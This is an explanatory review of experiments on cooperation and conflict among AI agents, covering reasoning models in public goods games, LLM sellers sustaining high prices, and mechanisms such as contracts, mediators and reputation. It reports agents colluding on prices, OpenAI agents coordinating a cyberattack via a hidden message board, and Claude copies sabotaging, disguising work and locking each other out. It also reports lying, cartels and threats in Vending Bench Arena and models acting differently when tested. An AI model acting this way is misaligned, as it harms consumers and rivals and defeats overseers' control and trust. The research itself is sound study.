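Two studies from 2025 suggest that models trained to reason at length before answering are more selfish. In one, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues), seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, an agent received 20 tokens, chose between a group with rewards and punishments and a group without them, and decided how much to contribute. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among its members. Each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if no one contributed.

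| Model | Average contribution | Average payoff per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |

The last five rows show reasoning models, all of which contributed less than the other four models. However, o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort. Payoffs still fell, at least partly because the agents also punished more relative to how much they rewarded, and each punishment took 3 tokens from its target and 1 from the punisher.

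*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones in six economic games and found that the reasoning models cooperated less and were less willing to enforce norms. Some of these games lasted only one round. In those games, free-riding gives the highest payoff, so a model that free-rides hasn't overlooked how others would react.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game had multiple rounds, but the agents' labels changed after every round, so no agent could recognise a particular free-rider and retaliate later. Members of the group with sanctions could punish a free-rider only within the same round. Reasoning models were quicker to find the selfish choice in games that offered little scope for reciprocity, but this doesn't show that reasoning would make a model defect against tit-for-tat, where cooperation is the better choice by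 simple arithmetic.

### Sellers that match prices

Language models also keep prices high, and they reach those prices much faster than Q-learners do. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, describes an earlier experiment by Sara Fish and colleagues in which GPT-4 agents, told to maximise long-run profit, reached high prices within a few dozen periods. Their written plans mentioned the danger of price wars, which suggests that they expected rivals to react. But as Lee warns, a model's stated reasons needn't reflect what produced its choice.

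Lee used the same kind of market as Calvano and colleagues, with four sellers instead of two and inexpensive models from four companies. The sellers couldn't communicate. When all four used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers captured none of it, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove buyers away.

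In mixed markets, Gemini charged the most and pulled prices up, but it earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it. Once the market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its price only about one time in five. Such infrequent retaliation would hardly deter a seller that tested it. If the other three charged the monopoly price of 2.05, a seller that cut its price to 1.50 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. The high prices in these markets therefore seem to have depended partly on rivals undercutting by only a little.

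Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reports a similar experiment in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Between three and eight agents with identical costs each tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Matching can itself deter undercutting, since a seller gains little from a price cut that everyone copies at once. Anthropic doesn't report whether the agents matched prices for that reason.

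### Copies that defect together and copies that fight

The same report describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic presents this as a failure caused by conformity, since agents with the same model and similar information tend to do the same thing. The result also supports the warning that similarity doesn't help agents that ignore it when they decide. Other agents have cooperated when their developers wanted them to work separately. Anderson describes how OpenAI's agents used a hidden message board to coordinate a cyberattack during a security evaluation.

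Anthropic's most detailed experiment gave three copies of a model incompatible tasks. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each of several Claude models. The agents soon took each other's work for deliberate obstruction. They sabotaged one another, disguised what they were doing and in many runs shut the others out.

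Some runs ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed on how to stop. They often apologised, removed their sabotage and asked for a person to decide. With Mythos 5, one of the most capable models in the test, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were never settled. The share of truces overstates how peaceful the Mythos 5 runs were, because in some of them one agent locked the others out before giving back control.

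Anthropic suspects that the outcome depends partly on whether a model considers what others are trying to do and how they will react. The weaker models repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals, and so kept escalating. On this account, they responded to each new obstacle, so they weren't treating their co-players' moves as fixed, but they failed to foresee that their response would provoke another obstacle. Anthropic also asks whether a model will stop and leave a decision to a person when it should.

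That second ability alone could explain much of the difference. A truce usually means setting aside the user's instruction, at least for a while, so a model that is more willing to interrupt its task will reach truces more often, even if it doesn't understand its rivals any better. In some Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest between the three versions, and the losers gave up their assignments.

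Training could also have changed the models' behavior without improving their understanding of others. Anderson gives an example from Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in the test, and Anthropic attributed this behavior to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

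The design may also exaggerate the differences between models, because a truce needs all three agents. If each agent agreed independently with probability 0.8, 51% of runs would end in a truce, compared with 97% at a probability of 0.99. Mixing models in the same run would show whether one agent that anticipates reactions can get two that don't to agree to a truce.

### What toy games can say about deployment

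The essay *why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* argues that experiments like most of these can't show how advanced agents will behave in the real world. Simple games leave out too much, while complicated ones make it hard to tell cooperativeness from general ability. Models react to irrelevant details of wording, and their training data probably covers the classic games. They may also be so bad at pursuing goals that their apparent cooperation is incompetence, and they may behave differently when they recognise a test.

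The evidence supports several of these complaints. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academics who could hide findings from a colleague, but agreed when Willis and colleagues set the story in commercial engineering. Grok's large contributions in Huynh and colleagues' game would have looked generous if the experimenters had recorded only how often groups reached the target.

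Experimenters can answer some of the objections by changing the design. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) calls the two moves "green" and "brown" so that models are less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma. This may not be enough, because Willis and colleagues' models seemed to recognise the game's structure even inside a story. But if models apply game theory whenever a situation has that structure, they may also do so in a real negotiation, which would make the games more informative about deployment. Huynh and colleagues address the worry about incompetence more directly by including rounds without any risk, which reveal contributions that serve no purpose.

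Anthropic's conflict experiment is harder to criticize as too simple, because it used ordinary software work and was inspired by behavior the company had seen in real use. But nobody can write down its payoffs, so it is unclear what the best reply to a saboteur would have been.

Apart from Anthropic's, most of these experiments used small, inexpensive or older models, and Lee's sellers and two of the five models tested by Huynh and colleagues ran with little or no reasoning. Companies may well use such models for routine dealings because they are cheap to run in large numbers, but the results are much weaker evidence of how the most capable agents behave.

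The essay proposes measuring separate properties of agents instead, such as how well they predict others' responses, whether they keep commitments to their own disadvantage, and how easily others can exploit them. Simulated dilemmas would then test whether those properties predict what happens when agents meet. This approach could be used to test Anthropic's explanation of the truces. Researchers could first ask each model how a rival would respond to being locked out, then check whether the models that answer best also make peace, controlling for differences in their willingness to stop and ask a person.

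## Reputation, mediators and contracts between agents

An agent that treats its co-player's moves as fixed will defect, because it counts only the 1 or 2 points it gains by defecting in the current round. One remedy is to train the agent to look further ahead, and another is to change the rules of the game so that defecting gains it nothing.

### Contracts

Suppose two players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 2.5 points. If both defect, the payments cancel. The payoffs become:

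| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Defect** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation now earns more whatever the co-player does, and this holds for any payment t above 2. Exploiting a cooperator yields 5 − t, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, and cooperating with a defector yields t, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection. If the payment is between 1 and 2, each player's best reply is the opposite of the other's move, as in Chicken. Once the contract is in force, an agent can cooperate without memory, patience or any idea of how its co-player would react.

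Deciding whether to sign is harder. Both players get 3 with the contract and 1 without it, but an agent sees this only if it predicts that the contract will change its co-player's behavior. Suppose it instead treats that behavior as fixed, and thinks the co-player will cooperate with probability c with or without the contract. It then expects 1 + 4c from defecting without the contract and 2.5 + 0.5c from cooperating under it, so it refuses to sign if it trusts the co-player enough to put c above 3/7, and signs if c is lower.

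In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), reinforcement learners could propose contracts and accept or refuse them. In a prisoner's dilemma with two, four or eight players, the learners reached full cooperation. Learners without contracts didn't, and neither did learners who could give each other part of their reward after the game. A selfish agent has no reason to make such a gift once the others have moved, so the possibility of gifts doesn't change how the agents play.

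Contracts were harder to learn in the river-cleaning game, where agents could offer a payment for each piece of waste removed. With four or eight agents, ordinary training gave poor results, probably because the agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to act under them. They did better when they first practised under random contracts and then learned which ones to propose and accept. The experimenters also made the task easier by fixing every term except the size of the payment, which the agents chose.

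### Sharing rewards

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, propose an agreement that doesn't mention moves at all. In reward exchange, each player keeps a share s of whatever it earns and gives the rest to the other players. With two players and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the results are:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
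| **Cooperate** | 3 | 5(1 − s) |
| **Defect** | 5s | 1 |

Cooperation is dominant if s, the share that each player keeps, is below 60%. This threshold is the game's self-interest level, the largest share that players can keep while still having a reason to cooperate. A low level means that the players' interests conflict sharply.

How much of their earnings players can keep depends on who receives the transfers. In one of the paper's examples, three players stand in a circle and each can help only the next. They can keep 75% of their earnings if each gives the rest to the player who can help it, but only 60% if each must split its transfer equally between the other two.

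Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated the level for more complicated games by experiment in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They trained independent learners until they behaved selfishly, then made them share more and more of their rewards. In a game where apples stop growing back if agents strip a patch bare, seven agents reached the best collective result when they kept 29% of their rewards, but not 33%. In the river-cleaning game, the level was between 25% and 29%. One agent there cleaned full-time, and its reward came from its share of the others' apples.

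Agents that share this much don't necessarily end up poorer, since they also receive a share of what the others earn. But most of each agent's income then depends on how well the others do their work, which independent firms might not accept. The estimates are cautious, because learners that had practised the game alone, and hadn't yet learned to compete, could cooperate with somewhat less sharing.

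### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that all the players know in advance. A good plan for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. The payoffs for the player choosing the row are then:

| | Co-player delegates | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
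| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Delegate** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating to the mediator never earns less than defecting, and it earns more if the co-player delegates too. The mediator retaliates within the round, so the payoff table includes the retaliation, and even an agent that treats its co-player's choice as fixed will take the retaliation into account. But this incentive is weaker than a contract's, because an agent that is sure its co-player will defect gains nothing by delegating.

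### Reputation and the choice of partners

Agents that change partners every round can still reward cooperation if they can see how a new partner behaved before. An agent benefits from a good reputation only through how later partners treat it. If those partners all defect against anyone who has ever defected, the calculation is the same as for grim trigger, and cooperating is at least as good as defecting when δ is at least 1/2. An agent that doesn't foresee those reactions will defect, because defecting gives it a higher payoff in the present round.

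Records can also mislead, because an agent that defects to punish a cheat looks like a cheat itself. Under a rule that the economist Robert Sugden described in 1986, agents lose their good standing only by defecting against someone in good standing. To apply this rule, an agent also has to know whether its partner's earlier partners were in good standing.

This problem appeared among the Q-learners in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019). In each round, every agent saw every other agent's last move and chose a partner, who couldn't refuse. When the experimenters paired agents at random instead, all of them learned to defect.

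Agents that could choose their partners also began by defecting. They then learned to seek out and exploit cooperators. This gave cooperators more games and more chances to earn. After about 5,000 episodes, agents began to retaliate against known defectors, and by 15,000 most of them played tit-for-tat and cooperated. During the transition, unconditional cooperators earned the most. A tit-for-tat player that had just punished another agent had a defection on its record, so fewer agents chose it.

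These learners had a purely selfish objective and treated the others as part of the environment. They could still learn the value of a good record, because the extra games it brought came soon enough to be counted as rewards for earlier cooperation. The payoffs may also have helped, since the lowest was 0 and a cooperator therefore lost nothing when an exploiter chose it as a partner.

### Six language models under each mechanism

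Tewolde and colleagues compared these mechanisms in CoopEval. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a Traveler's Dilemma, and a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, and the agents then voted and played under the winning proposal.

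On the scale below, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after simulated selection, in which users gradually switch to models that earn more. (Selection used replicator dynamics, which needs a score for each match-up, and reputation games with changing partners don't provide one.)

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
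| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

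Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated more than rarely, and selection removed it. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection brought cooperation close to its maximum, partly by removing models that used the mechanisms badly. Under mediation, for example, GPT-4o scored 0.24 on average, while Claude and both versions of Gemini scored above 0.85. The near-perfect scores therefore come from a population of the models that had done best.

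### Why equal mechanisms gave unequal results

Tewolde and colleagues' folk theorem covers repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller form of reputation, so in theory these mechanisms should work equally well. But the theorem shows only that a cooperative equilibrium exists, not that agents will find it, and the mechanisms differ in how many agents must choose the right strategy to reach it.

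A single good contract proposal may be enough for agents to cooperate. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant, and the agents could reject the bad ones in the vote. They then needed little further thought to sign and cooperate. Mediation also needs only one good design, but GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which explains much of mediation's lower average.

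When a game is repeated, each agent has to find a policy that makes cooperation worthwhile for the others. This is harder with three players, because retaliating against one defector also hurts the third player. The score fell from 0.77 in the prisoner's dilemma to 0.33 in the public goods game.

Reputation also depends on strangers rewarding an agent's good record, which these models didn't do reliably. They cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. Defecting can be sensible in such a population, so the low scores don't prove that the models failed to look ahead.

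One result does seem to conflict with foresight. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler records, the score rose from 0.32 at δ = 0.9 to 0.54 at δ = 0.7, although a shorter future should make a good reputation less valuable. The scoring method could explain some of the rise, because Tewolde and colleagues gave later rounds less weight when δ was lower, and the models cooperated most with partners with no history, who are most common at the start.

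The models' written reasoning fits the distinction between mechanisms that require foresight and those that don't. Under repetition and reputation, models often discussed how to influence what others would do later, but they hardly ever did so under mediation and contracts.

### When one provider advises both sides

An AI provider whose clients deal with each other influences both sides of the game, much as a mediator does. In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) study providers that each try to maximise their clients' total payoff, assuming that clients follow the advice they get.

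Suppose one provider advises 90% of the players in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, another advises 10%, and players meet at random. Most of the large provider's clients meet each other, so it does best to tell them all to cooperate. The small provider tells its clients to defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the large provider's clients average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and the small provider's clients average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The large provider doesn't need evidential reasoning to choose cooperation, just as a developer who chooses the program for both copies doesn't.

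This arrangement may not last if clients can switch providers. They would have a reason to move to the small provider, and once the large one advised fewer than half of the players, telling all its clients to cooperate would no longer be its best policy. Shaki and colleagues keep the shares fixed and leave switching for future work.

For repeated games, a "folk theorem for LLMs" shows that providers who are patient enough can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the others could force it down to. The equilibrium is approximate, so a provider might still gain a very small amount by departing from it. The main difficulty in the proof is that providers see what their clients' co-players did but not which provider advised them, so they may notice too many defections without knowing which provider to punish.

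The solution is to review one provider at a time:

1. The provider under review usually follows the agreed plan, but at secret, random times it makes a test move that visibly changes how its clients behave.
2. Everyone knows its share of the clients, and therefore the largest disturbance it could cause alone.
3. If a different provider cheats often, some of its cheating will coincide with a test. The combined disturbance is then too large for one provider, which clears the provider under review, and the review moves on to the next.
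4. If the disturbances are never too large but happen more often than the tests should, the others punish the provider under review for a fixed period.

This proof assumes that clients are obedient and shares are publicly known, and it doesn't establish whether providers would find such a scheme by themselves. Like the original folk theorem, it also allows many outcomes that are bad for everyone.

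### Enforcement, unequal terms and collusion

In Christoffersen and colleagues' simulations, agents cannot break a contract because signing it directly changes their rewards. Outside these simulations, someone has to detect a defection and collect the payment. Willis and colleagues' 2023 paper suggests courts, smart contracts (programs that carry out a payment automatically when set conditions are met), and agents that can inspect each other's code. All of these depend on good information. Reward exchange removes the need to define defection, but it gives each agent a reason to hide what it earns.

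Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if one agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium maximises the agents' total reward. But the proposer takes the whole gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and refusing the contract leaves the other player with 1. The proposer can therefore demand a fee of 2 for mutual cooperation and end up with 5, as much as it would get by exploiting a cooperator. If several agents can propose contracts, some equilibria no longer maximise the total reward.

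Every agent votes in CoopEval, but the outcomes were still unequal. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Voting also doesn't remove the worst equilibrium. If every agent expects the others to reject all contracts and defect, none can do better by acting differently.

Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same mechanisms can help agents collude against outsiders. Suppose the two sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market can charge either 1.78 or the competitive price, and they agree that a seller who undercuts the other must pay the other more than 6.1 per 100 potential customers. Charging 1.78 then becomes the dominant strategy for both, without the long training that Q-learners need. Such a contract would at least be an explicit agreement, which competition law already targets. If both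 sellers instead took their prices from the same AI provider, it could recommend 1.78 to each without any agreement between them.
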